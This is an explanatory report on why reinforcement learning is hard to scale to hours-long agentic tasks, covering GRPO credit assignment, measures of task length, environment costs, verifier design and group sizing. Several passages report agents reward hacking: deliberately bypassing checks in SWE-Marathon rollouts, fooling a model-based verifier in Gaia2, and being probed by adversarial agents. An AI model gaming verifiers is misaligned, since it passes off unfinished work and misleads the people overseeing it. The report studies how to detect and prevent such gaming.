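# Obstacles to scaling reinforcement learning to very long agentic tasks

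## Episodes, rewards and what makes a task long

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. AI developers use RL to train agents, which are language models that act over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reading the results. RL becomes less effective and more expensive as each attempt grows from minutes to hours, for statistical, engineering and financial reasons.

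Long attempts are a fairly recent concern for language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes how attempts grew. In 2022 and 2023, developers trained chatbots on human preferences, and an attempt was a single reply of about 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then trained reasoning models with rewards for correct answers in mathematics and code, and attempts at the hardest problems ran past 30,000 tokens. Agents, which researchers began to train this way in 2024, take ten to more than a hundred steps per attempt and use 100,000 to a million tokens.

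Game-playing systems had learned from long episodes earlier. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, trained on matches of about 45 minutes and some 20,000 moves. But its developers could simulate well over a century of play per day and rewarded intermediate events such as gold earned and enemies killed. Someone training an agent to repair software usually has neither advantage.

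### The training loop

An agent might be asked to fix a bug in an open-source Python library. Its environment, the software world it acts in, is an isolated copy of the library's repository with a shell and a file editor. The prompt contains a user's complaint that a function returns the wrong date in some time zones. The model writes some reasoning and a command that searches the code. The harness, the program around the model that formats its tools, prompts and memory, runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads next. An action and the environment's response make up one turn. Over the following turns, the agent opens a file, reproduces the bug in a short script, edits the function, breaks something else, repairs that and declares the job finished.

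RL researchers call a complete attempt like this a rollout or an episode, and its written record a trajectory. When the rollout ends, a verifier checks the result and issues the reward. In this example, the verifier is a set of unit tests that the agent has not seen. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li et al., 2026) describes two ways of turning test results into a number. If 18 of 20 tests pass, a pass-fraction reward is 0.9, while an all-or-nothing reward is 0 because only a fully correct repair earns 1. The pass fraction separates near misses from hopeless attempts, but it can also give credit to a patch whose whole approach is wrong. Both are outcome rewards, meaning the verifier gives a single score for the final result. Researchers call such rewards sparse because the steps before the end receive no score.

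The training program collects several rollouts of this task and of many others, uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights, and repeats the process with the adjusted model on the next batch of tasks.

### From reward to update

The conversion rests on the policy gradient. RL researchers call the model under training the policy, and treat it as a rule that gives probabilities to its next actions. Let θ stand for the model's weights and J(θ) for the average reward that the model earns with them. The direction in which to move the weights is

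∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A · ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ; θ) ]

where aₜ is a token that the model wrote, hₜ is everything that came before it in the trajectory, and π(aₜ | hₜ; θ) is the probability that the model gave to that token. The term ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make the token more probable. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than expected, and E is an average over rollouts. So for each token the algorithm works out how to make it more likely, multiplies that change by the advantage, and adds up the results. A positive advantage makes the tokens of a rollout more likely in similar situations, and a negative one makes them less likely.

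The formula has no term for the environment, even though the environment produced much of the trajectory. A trajectory's probability is the product of the model's probabilities for its own tokens and the environment's probabilities for its responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's part drops out of the gradient because the model's weights don't affect how a shell responds to a given command. The trainer therefore doesn't need a mathematical model of the shell. In practice, Pu and colleagues multiply each token's contribution by a mask that is 1 for tokens the agent wrote and 0 for tool output.

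Computing an advantage requires some estimate of the expected reward. Subtracting that estimate leaves the average update pointing the same way and makes it much less noisy: a success on a task that the model nearly always solves should change little. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets the estimate from a value model, a second model that predicts the eventual reward from a point partway through a rollout. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without one. It runs the same task several times and compares the rewards within this group:

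advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the agent attempts the date bug four times and succeeds once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. With two successes and two failures, the advantages are +1 and −1. With four failures, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Pu and colleagues give the general rule that when one of n rollouts succeeds, it gets an advantage of √(n−1) and each failure gets −1/√(n−1). In a group of 16, the success gets +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26, so one lucky trajectory dominates the update.

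Every token that the agent wrote in a rollout receives the same advantage. If one of the three failed attempts found the right file, reproduced the bug, and went wrong only in the last edit, its correct steps still get −0.58. If the successful attempt wasted ten turns in an irrelevant module, those turns get +1.73. The method can still work because, over many rollouts, useful actions appear more often in successes than in failures, while the effects of irrelevant ones tend to cancel out. Zhang calls this uniform credit a crude approximation that holds up for shorter trajectories but becomes less informative as they lengthen, since one number covers more decisions.

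Tokens with the same advantage can have different weights in the update. Pu and colleagues point out that the original GRPO formula averages over the tokens of each rollout before averaging over rollouts. A token in a 100,000-token rollout therefore counts a tenth as much as one in a 10,000-token rollout. This penalizes long attempts in which an agent makes a mistake and recovers, the attempts that a trainer of long-horizon agents most wants to learn from. Pu and colleagues instead average over all the agent's tokens in the batch, weighting them equally.

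### Four measures of length

"Horizon" is the usual word for the length of a task, and people use it for at least four different quantities: the number of turns, the number of tokens, the running time of the rollout, and the time that a skilled person would need. Zhang cites a setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Suppose that the date repair matches those averages, and that the model wrote 40,000 of the tokens itself at 50 per second. With four minutes of waiting for tools, the rollout takes about 17 minutes. Suppose also that a competent programmer new to the library would need two hours. Small changes in the circumstances then move one measure and leave the others nearly where they were:

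| Circumstances | Turns | Tokens | Running time | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 64 | 131,000 | 17 min | 2 h |
| Busy server generates 10 tokens per second | 64 | 131,000 | 71 min | 2 h |
| Harness accepts several commands at once | 25 | 131,000 | 17 min | 2 h |
| Eight test runs each print 15,000 more tokens of logs | 64 | 251,000 | about 17 min | 2 h |
| The person is the library's maintainer | 64 | 131,000 | 17 min | 20 min |

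Which measure matters depends on the problem. The number of turns affects how many decisions share one reward. Tokens fill the model's context (the text it can take in at once) and account for much of the cost per task. Running time determines how long machines wait for the slowest rollout, and measured rollout durations vary widely. The time a human would need is a rough guide to a task's difficulty and economic value, but not to how much a training run has to process.

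*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to complete it, which is close to the count of turns. The paper treats the horizon as a property of the task, whichever system attempts it. This definition is useful in theory but hard to apply in practice, because the count changes with the harness, as the table shows. The paper's distinction between a long horizon, a long context and long-term memory is more reliable. Context length is the number of tokens a model can attend to at once, and long-term memory is whether information survives from one step or session to a later one. An agent can finish a task of several hundred turns within a modest context if its harness replaces earlier parts of the trajectory with a summary, a technique known as compaction.

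### METR's time horizon

The best-known figures for the length of task that AI can handle are in human time. They come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements by a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times as the task's length. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

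p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(b · log t − a))

Here t is the human time, p(t) is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds, and a and b are fitted to that agent's results. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p(t) = 0.5, where log t = a/b. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which p(t) = 0.8.

METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. Repeating a task also does not make it longer. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one.

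The horizons have grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for the last figure runs from 5 to 66 hours because there are too few hard tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, puts the same model's horizon at about 4 hours at the stricter 80% level. Some estimates give the strongest models of late 2026 horizons of 30 to 40 hours, but these are extrapolated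 from an index of general capability.

METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), broadened the tests. It added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

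Estimated time horizons are much shorter outside METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on the company's own research work, estimates that its agents succeeded on 46% of tasks needing two to four hours of human work in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Because the agents failed slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on that work is far below the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes inside Google. Much of the gap probably comes from the tasks. METR's are mostly self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scored, and its human times come from people with little prior context, who are slower than insiders.

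The scale of human task time is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The growth rate seems more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human times shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

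None of these figures measures the length of the episodes a model trained on. A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and METR notes that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed on several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. A model can also apply skills from shorter training tasks to longer ones. Pu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to operate simulated everyday apps, then allowed it more turns and context at test time than during training. Conversely, an agent that waits hours for a program to compile has a long episode, even if the same job would need only five minutes of a person's attention.

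### The obstacles in order

Training an agent on hours-long tasks requires tasks that the agent can attempt repeatedly from the same starting point, with a verifier that reliably distinguishes good work from bad. The model must succeed on some attempts and fail on others, or comparing the group of attempts provides no training signal. Even then, the trainer has to work out which of several hundred actions deserve credit, and may try to make this easier by training on pieces of the task. Each update also needs many long rollouts, and each rollout occupies both the model and a running environment. Rollouts of the same task finish at very different times, so fast ones leave hardware idle while slow ones continue. Asynchronous training keeps the hardware busy by updating the model without waiting for every rollout to finish, but some of the data then come from an out-of-date version of the model.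 When rewards rise, the trainer still has to find out whether the agent has become better at long tasks in general or only at these tasks with these tools.

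## Choosing long tasks that can be repeated and graded

Before training on a task, a developer must be able to restore its starting state exactly, run many attempts from that state in parallel, and trust the verifier's score. The date bug task easily meets these conditions. A container image, which packages an operating system with its files and programs, preserves the repository as it was before the fix. The developer can start 16 identical copies, delete them, and start 16 more the next day. The unit tests finish in seconds and give the same result each time.

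All of this gets harder as tasks get longer. A day of professional work often involves several systems. In the talk *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work*, Garg (2026), chief executive of the environment company Theta Software, describes an agent repairing a failed deployment. The agent reads logs from GitHub and Amazon's cloud service, changes the code, opens a pull request (a proposed change to the code) and triggers a new deployment. Resetting that task means returning the repository, the cloud account and any database to matching earlier states, and every parallel attempt needs its own copies of them.

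On longer tasks, parallel attempts also occupy machines for longer and diverge more. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) present 20 software projects that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Agents get 2 to 10 hours for each. They warn that differences in machine scheduling, caching and tool output can change the course of a run this long. Two attempts with the same start may therefore end differently for reasons unrelated to the agent's decisions, and an algorithm that compares rewards within a group wrongly attributes the difference to those decisions.

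Longer tasks are harder to verify reliably because they have more requirements. Suppose a verifier gives a reward only if every check passes, and each check independently rejects correct work 1% of the time. With 10 checks, it rejects about 10% of correct solutions. With 100 checks, it rejects 63%. Desai and colleagues encountered another difficulty. If all the tests are hidden, the instructions for a long task may have to be unnaturally specific, because the agent lacks the feedback that a developer would normally get while working. Most of their tasks therefore include visible tests that the agent can run freely, and stricter hidden tests that determine the final score.

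### Patel's grindability argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that a domain must be "grindable" as well as verifiable before models can make fast progress in it. His example is computer use, where an agent operates ordinary software and websites. Progress there has been much slower than in coding, even though success is easy to check, since the agent either ordered the right item or didn't. He attributes this partly to causes such as a shortage of good visual training data and the amount of context that video takes up, but he thinks people underrate how hard the tasks are to repeat.

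He calls a task grindable if a developer can run many parallel rollouts against a deterministic simulator that replays from the same point. In coding, a thousand agents can each get an identical container and try to build the same missing feature. But Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practicing the same checkout on its website. In his view, repetition matters so much because models learn very little from each attempt.

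Patel extends the argument to starting a business, winning court cases, trading profitably and helping a candidate win an election. The result may take months or years to arrive, and by then the world has changed. Nobody can rerun the campaign a thousand times, changing one decision each time, to find out which ones mattered. RL researchers call such settings reset-free and non-stationary, and have long recognized learning in them as an open problem.

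For computer use, the usual response is to build copies of real applications. *CUA-Gym* (2026) argues, much as Patel does, that logins, rate limits and unreproducible state make real websites unsuitable for RL. Its developers used AI agents to build 94 mock web applications whose state a program can set, inspect and restore. Patel had earlier called cloning applications too labor-intensive to scale, but he expected great progress in computer use once AI could build faithful clones by itself.

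Much of that automation arrived within months. In *WebAnything*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 244 websites from their URLs without programming each one by hand, and produced 12,984 tasks for them. *SoftwareGym* (2026) describes 182 generated desktop applications, and *MintAct* (2026) reports RL on about 16,300 tasks in 3,348 generated mobile and desktop environments.

These numbers measure the supply of environments better than their fidelity. The *SoftwareGym* applications passed 91.5% of interface tasks on average, so an agent could sometimes fail because the application was broken. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, quote a lab researcher who complained that what everyone does is "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful."

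So Patel's argument is now much weaker for computer use, as he predicted, but cloned software doesn't help much with his other examples. A simulated trial needs a simulated judge, jury and opposing lawyer, and an agent that trains against them learns what persuades the simulation. Developers are betting that skills learned in domains where tasks can be replayed will carry over to other domains, which Patel regards as an open question.

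### What environments cost

Barber and Denain interviewed people at environment startups and at large and small AI developers. Several said a single task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though complex software engineering tasks can, rarely, cost $20,000. A replica of a simple website costs around $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product like Slack. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter, and exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of website replicas to develop its ChatGPT Agent.

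A replica can support hundreds of tasks, which lowers its price per task. A $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,000 to the price of each task if it is used for 300 of them. A coding environment more often holds one task, but it is relatively cheap to set up. A bad task can waste computing as well as its purchase price. The environment company Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task in training.

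Money is not the main constraint, according to these interviews. One founder said that experts are fairly easy to find, but that managing them and controlling the quality of their work is hard. Interviewees consistently said that the most important mark of quality is resistance to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. They also said that a grader rarely works on the first try.

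The history of open-source projects is a natural source of coding tasks, but most of it is unusable. Kourabi and Patel write that SWE-rebench began with 450,000 pull requests and ended with 21,336 tasks, a yield of less than 5%. A usable pull request had to solve a clearly described problem and include tests, at least one of which failed before the change and passed after it. Because a pull request usually covers one change, this method is unlikely to supply many tasks on the scale of those in SWE-Marathon, for which 11 people wrote 20 projects individually.

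### Generated tasks that leave too little to do

Generating tasks with AI avoids this shortage, but a generated task can run perfectly and still be too easy. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* that the model building an environment may do the key work in advance. In their example, the agent is supposed to implement a core function, but the environment already contains that function and the agent only has to change one constant. Ordinary checks would not reveal the problem, because the reference solution passes and the tests are correct.

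Their system, TerminalHorizon, looks for such gaps by having a separate agent, the challenger, attempt each new task given only the instructions and the environment. A reviewing model then compares the attempt with the original plan to identify why any planned work was skipped. If the challenger found an efficient route through the real problem, the task can stay as it is. If the environment already contained the answer, the agent that built the task removes it, updates the tests, and sends the task back to the challenger. TerminalHorizon can then lengthen an accepted task by adding requirements that depend on earlier results, rather than unrelated chores.

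The process produced 1,535 environments. A strong model's attempts averaged 52.8 turns, compared with 3.9 to 15.6 turns on samples from nine other generated datasets under the same settings. Zou and colleagues fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on 2,852 of the attempts, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, rose from 41.6% to 55.8%. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded attempts, and did no RL. The result is good evidence that the tasks produce useful demonstrations, but it doesn't show how reliably the verifiers would grade an agent that trains on their rewards for weeks.

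### Why a wrongly rewarded long rollout does so much harm

Verifiers often have weaknesses that an agent could find. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found exploitable verifiers in 22% of 1,860 terminal tasks and showed that automated rounds of attack and repair can make verifiers considerably harder to fool.

Desai and colleagues give three reasons to expect more reward hacking on long tasks. An agent with several hours has time to study its surroundings and try a shortcut that takes dozens of steps. A verifier with many parts can go wrong in more places. Cheating also often takes less work. Attempted shortcuts used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task.

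Agents tried a shortcut in 13.8% of their 1,300 rollouts, and 10.2% of rollouts ended with a deliberate bypass in the submitted work. None of the bypasses the audit found earned a reward, because the benchmark combines several layers of checks, including attacks on each task before its release. The audit could miss cheating that left no trace, so the true rates may be higher. Still, this suggests that careful design can protect even very long tasks, at least for a set of 20 that people have examined one by one.

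GRPO gives every turn in a rollout the same credit, so when a hack succeeds during training, the update also reinforces the turns in which the agent searched for the weakness. If a 300-turn hack is the only rewarded rollout in its group, it dominates the update, which reinforces all 300 turns.

Honest successes are also rarer on harder tasks, so hacks can make up a larger share of the rewards. Suppose 1% of attempts at any task fool the verifier. If agents honestly succeed half of the time, about 2% of the rewarded rollouts are hacks, but if they honestly succeed only 1% of the time, half are hacks, and the model learns as much from cheating as from real solutions. In RL experiments with *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fool a model-based verifier, and the developers had to add a further check.

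### How Reflection chose tasks for Beam

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in detail how the company tried to keep such tasks out of a large training run. Reflection collected several million tasks from open-source collections, vendors and its own generators, and kept nearly one million for Beam, an open-weight model. The tasks ranged from mathematics questions to software engineering, so many were short. Reflection found vendors' tasks good but expensive. At the prices Barber and Denain report, a million vendor tasks would cost between $200 million and $2 billion.

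For software engineering, Reflection had agents turn real code changes into tasks. An agent took the repository from before a change, worked out how to install and run it, and wrote a verifier that the old code had to fail and the new code had to pass. To create larger tasks, other agents removed a substantial feature from a working program, and the model being trained had to rebuild it.

Terminal tasks, which an agent carries out through the command line, had to pass what Reflection calls oracle and no-op checks. The oracle script runs the reference solution and had to earn the full reward in all five runs. The no-op script does nothing and had to earn zero in all five runs. These checks take little compute and catch many broken environments, but they are weak evidence of reliability. A verifier that randomly rejects the correct solution one time in ten would still pass five oracle runs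 59% of the time. The checks also test the verifier on only one correct solution and one incorrect one.

Reflection used model-based judges to look for subtler faults in the software tasks. The ambiguity judge looked for tests that required something the agent had no way to know. For instance, the hidden tests for the date bug might call the repaired function with a new argument named "tz" that wasn't in the user's complaint, so most correct repairs would fail. Where practical, the judge wrote a reasonable alternative solution and ran it to see whether the verifier rejected it.

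The verifier-strength judge looked for tests that were too lenient. It listed the requirements before it saw the hidden tests, checked whether breaking each requirement would make a test fail, and tried to write incomplete solutions that would pass. For example, if the date tests covered only two time zones, a patch that fixed only those two would pass and expose the gap. Reflection discarded the tasks that failed these reviews.

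Reflection also tested terminal tasks by running agents on them. It dropped any task that a strong model failed to solve within a fixed number of attempts, though it acknowledged that repeated failure does not prove a task impossible. This is a sensible way to remove broken tasks, but it probably also removes some of the longest and hardest valid ones. Reflection then gave an adversarial agent a catalog of known reward hacks, instructed it to earn full marks with wrong or incomplete work, and removed every task on which the agent succeeded.

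Reflection continued selecting tasks during training. Another judge examined submissions for software and terminal tasks that had passed their verifiers, and Reflection gave flagged submissions the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length. As the model found new hacks, staff updated the judge's instructions and removed tasks, so the pool shrank over time.

Most of these steps rely on AI models to check the work of other AI models, and models of the same family may share blind spots. Reflection's experience with generated office tasks suggests that this is a serious problem. The tasks had all passed a quality gate that used the same model family that wrote them, but when Reflection applied a filter from a different family, only about 42% passed. Some of the rejected tasks may have been sound, but passing the first gate was clearly weaker evidence of quality than it had seemed.

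### Grading work that has no test

Many long professional tasks produce a document that unit tests cannot check. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes RL on such tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations. The company generates each task together with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a model marks as met or unmet.

The wording of each criterion determines what the agent learns. In one of Paper Instruments' examples, the agent writes a note to a board about a financial forecast. A good note explains what the board can approve now and what lawyers must still clear. Requiring the phrase "sole forecast basis" rejects good notes that put the point differently, while asking only for a useful forecast update accepts notes that never mention the lawyers. The company's version names the items in each category and requires the note to keep the two categories apart.

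The company decided against using real customers' requests, partly because customers leave so much unstated. A customer who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue. A rubric based on that customer's preferred answer would penalize an agent that reasonably ranked the companies by market value.

After training, the model scored 4.1 points higher on average than its base model on six benchmarks of knowledge work, so rubric rewards can evidently teach something useful. Paper Instruments attributes reliable grading to well-drawn criteria rather than simply to a stronger grader, but evidence from shorter tasks suggests that the grader also matters a great deal. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training runs that used a weak grader with runs that used a strong one. On medical tasks, about 39% of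 the criteria that the weak grader newly credited were credited wrongly at first, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. The strong grader's share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Long rollouts are also harder to judge. Garg argues that the judge needs direct access to the environment, because a trajectory may show that the agent requested a new deployment but not whether the deployment worked. The access should be read-only so that the judge cannot alter what it is grading. The trajectory may also be too long for the judge's context, so Garg suggests storing it in a database that the judge can search. A more detailed rubric can provide more feedback on long work, but he warns that too many criteria can make the judge's scores inconsistent.

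## Getting a mix of successes and failures

Even with a perfect verifier, GRPO learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails, and this becomes more likely as tasks get longer.

### How success falls with length

Suppose a task consists of independent steps that each succeed 99% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. The agent then completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and 500 steps with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

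steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

Here p is the success rate of a single step. When p is 99%, the agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Raising p to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps and increases the agent's success rate on the 500-step task from 0.7% to 61%.

One error often leads to another. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers and had them look up one word per turn and add its number to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs. The more errors the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Planted errors did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

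In longer agentic tasks, errors also tend to follow errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in software engineering, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. Some of that gap may arise because harder tasks have more wrong steps overall. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) raises this problem about observational data of this kind.

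However, an agent can notice and repair its errors. If it errs on 1% of steps but repairs 80% of those errors, only 0.2% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and it completes 500 steps 37% of the time. Measured repair rates can be much lower. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, later corrected 18.74% of its erroneous steps on two tool-use benchmarks. With that repair rate and the same 1% error rate, an agent would complete 500 steps only 1.7% of the time.

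Steps also differ in difficulty. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors in long puzzles were concentrated on a few hard steps. If 490 steps always succeed and 10 succeed half the time, the average success rate per step is still 99%, but the agent completes the task only 0.1% of the time.

A formula that assumes independent steps can overestimate or underestimate success on long tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. One model succeeded on 22.2% of long tasks, while the formula predicted 33.0%. Yet the average success rate across models was no lower on very long tasks (52.1%) than on long ones (50.5%).

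Differences between tasks make such averages hard to interpret. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human fit METR's early data well. He later withdrew the idea, reporting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents do better beyond their 50% horizon than a constant rate predicts. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a curve drawn across many tasks cannot show whether failure becomes less likely as an agent works or whether some tasks are just easier.

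Suppose the agent errs on 0.1% of steps in half of its tasks and on 3% of steps in the other half. Over 500 steps, it succeeds on 61% of attempts at the easier tasks and almost never on the harder ones. Its average success rate is 30%, but it learns almost nothing from the harder half. A developer therefore needs the success rate for each task, not just the average, to choose which tasks to train on.

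### The chance of a mixed group

If each of n rollouts independently succeeds with probability p, all of them succeed with probability pⁿ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the group contains both outcomes is what remains:

P(mixed) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

Pu and colleagues call this the task's signal coverage. It is low for tasks that the agent almost never solves and also for tasks that it almost always solves:

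| Success rate per rollout | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 32 rollouts | 244 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (nearly mastered) | 8% | 15% | 28% | 91% |
| 37% (the 100-step task) | 97% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 81% | over 99% |
| 0.7% (the 500-step task) | 5% | 10% | 19% | 80% |

On hard tasks pⁿ is negligible, so Pu and colleagues choose the group size for a desired coverage τ with a simpler rule:

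n ≥ ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

For an 80% chance of getting both a success and a failure, a task with a 5% success rate needs a group of 32 rollouts. A 500-step task with a 99% success rate per step needs about 240. The required number roughly doubles whenever the task's success rate halves. At 99% per step, that happens every 69 steps, so the group size has to grow exponentially with task length. If each step takes about 2,000 tokens, 240 attempts at the 500-step task use about 240 million tokens for a single update.

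The rule also requires an estimate of p, which Pu and colleagues get from a pilot run with the untrained model. This estimate is difficult to get for very hard tasks. If the true success rate is 0.7%, there is about a 50% chance that 100 pilot attempts will all fail and the task will look impossible.

A mixed group can still give a poor signal if it contains only one success, which then dominates the update. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the one success has an advantage as large as those of all the failures combined. Larger groups make lone successes less common. On a task with a 5% success rate, 83% of mixed groups of eight contain exactly one success, compared with 40% of mixed groups of 32.

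### CANOPY

CANOPY, a method Pu and colleagues published in September 2026, gets both successes and failures mainly by making many attempts at each task. They used it to train Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write Python code to operate nine simulated apps, such as email and payments. Hidden tests check the apps' final state.

The training set had only 90 tasks. The model attempted each task 32 times before every update, which came to 2,880 rollouts per update and 259,200 over 90 updates. Rollouts averaged 42.5 turns, with a limit of 50 turns and 32,000 tokens.

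Pu and colleagues kept the hardest tasks in the pool, used an all-or-nothing reward, and gave the model no demonstrations. They made one update from each batch of rollouts and then discarded the batch. To preserve some variety in the model's behavior as it trained repeatedly on the same 90 tasks, they added a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the original model.

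One study excluded rollouts that ended because of a server fault, since these would otherwise look like failures by the agent. Earlier runs with silent server faults leveled off near 47% on the test tasks, while comparable runs on stable servers reached 73% to 74%.

The trained model completed 86.9% of AppWorld's normal test tasks and 67.6% of a harder set that includes apps absent from training. It ranked first on the public leaderboard in February 2026, although systems using larger closed models have since reported higher scores. The leaderboard run allowed 100 turns and 61,000 tokens. Over four runs with those limits, the model averaged 83.2% and 66.1%, compared with 32.4% and 19.7% for the original model.

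To see which choices mattered, Pu and colleagues retrained the model with one setting changed at a time. These scores are for the normal test tasks under the training limits:

| Version | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.5% | |
| Pass-fraction reward | 77.7% | −1.8 |
| Loss averaged within each rollout first | 74.1% | −5.4 |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5% | −6.0 |
| No KL penalty | 72.5% | −7.0 |
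| 8 rollouts per task | 63.1% | −16.4 |
| Two updates from each batch | 62.1% | −17.4 |

The loss of 16.4 points with smaller groups is the main evidence for making many attempts at each task, but it probably overstates the benefit of having both successes and failures in a group. The version with eight attempts per task trained on a quarter as much data, and Pu and colleagues did not test it with equal compute. Also, in the main run, groups with only failures disappeared within about ten updates, and groups with only successes then became the larger problem. The extra attempts must therefore have helped partly by catching rare failures or by making the updates less noisy. Each version was trained only once, so the small differences are uncertain too.

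The approach also worked for software repair. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with 16 rollouts per task on 5,639 tasks from 1,667 code repositories, none of which appear in the test set. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. This makes it less likely that the method works only on AppWorld, but they did not compare group sizes on software repair.

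The AppWorld results come from a pool of 90 tasks, so they are a limited guide for developers who have more. The model attempted each task 2,880 times, which makes sense when there is nothing else to train on. With a larger pool and a fixed number of rollouts, more attempts per task mean fewer tasks per update. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) varied this balance while training a small model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The model solved 25.4% of puzzles with unfamiliar symbols when trained with four attempts per task, compared with 20.2% when trained with 32. Large groups are most useful for tasks where smaller groups rarely contain both a success and a failure. At a success rate of 20%, a group of eight attempts already contains both 83% of the time. Pu and colleagues suggest adjusting the group size to each task's current success rate, but they have not tested this.

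CANOPY's rollouts were fairly short, and the original model already solved 22.8% of the normal test tasks under the training limits, so the results do not show that larger groups would be practical for tasks with hundreds of turns and a success rate below 1%.

### Leaving out the hard tasks

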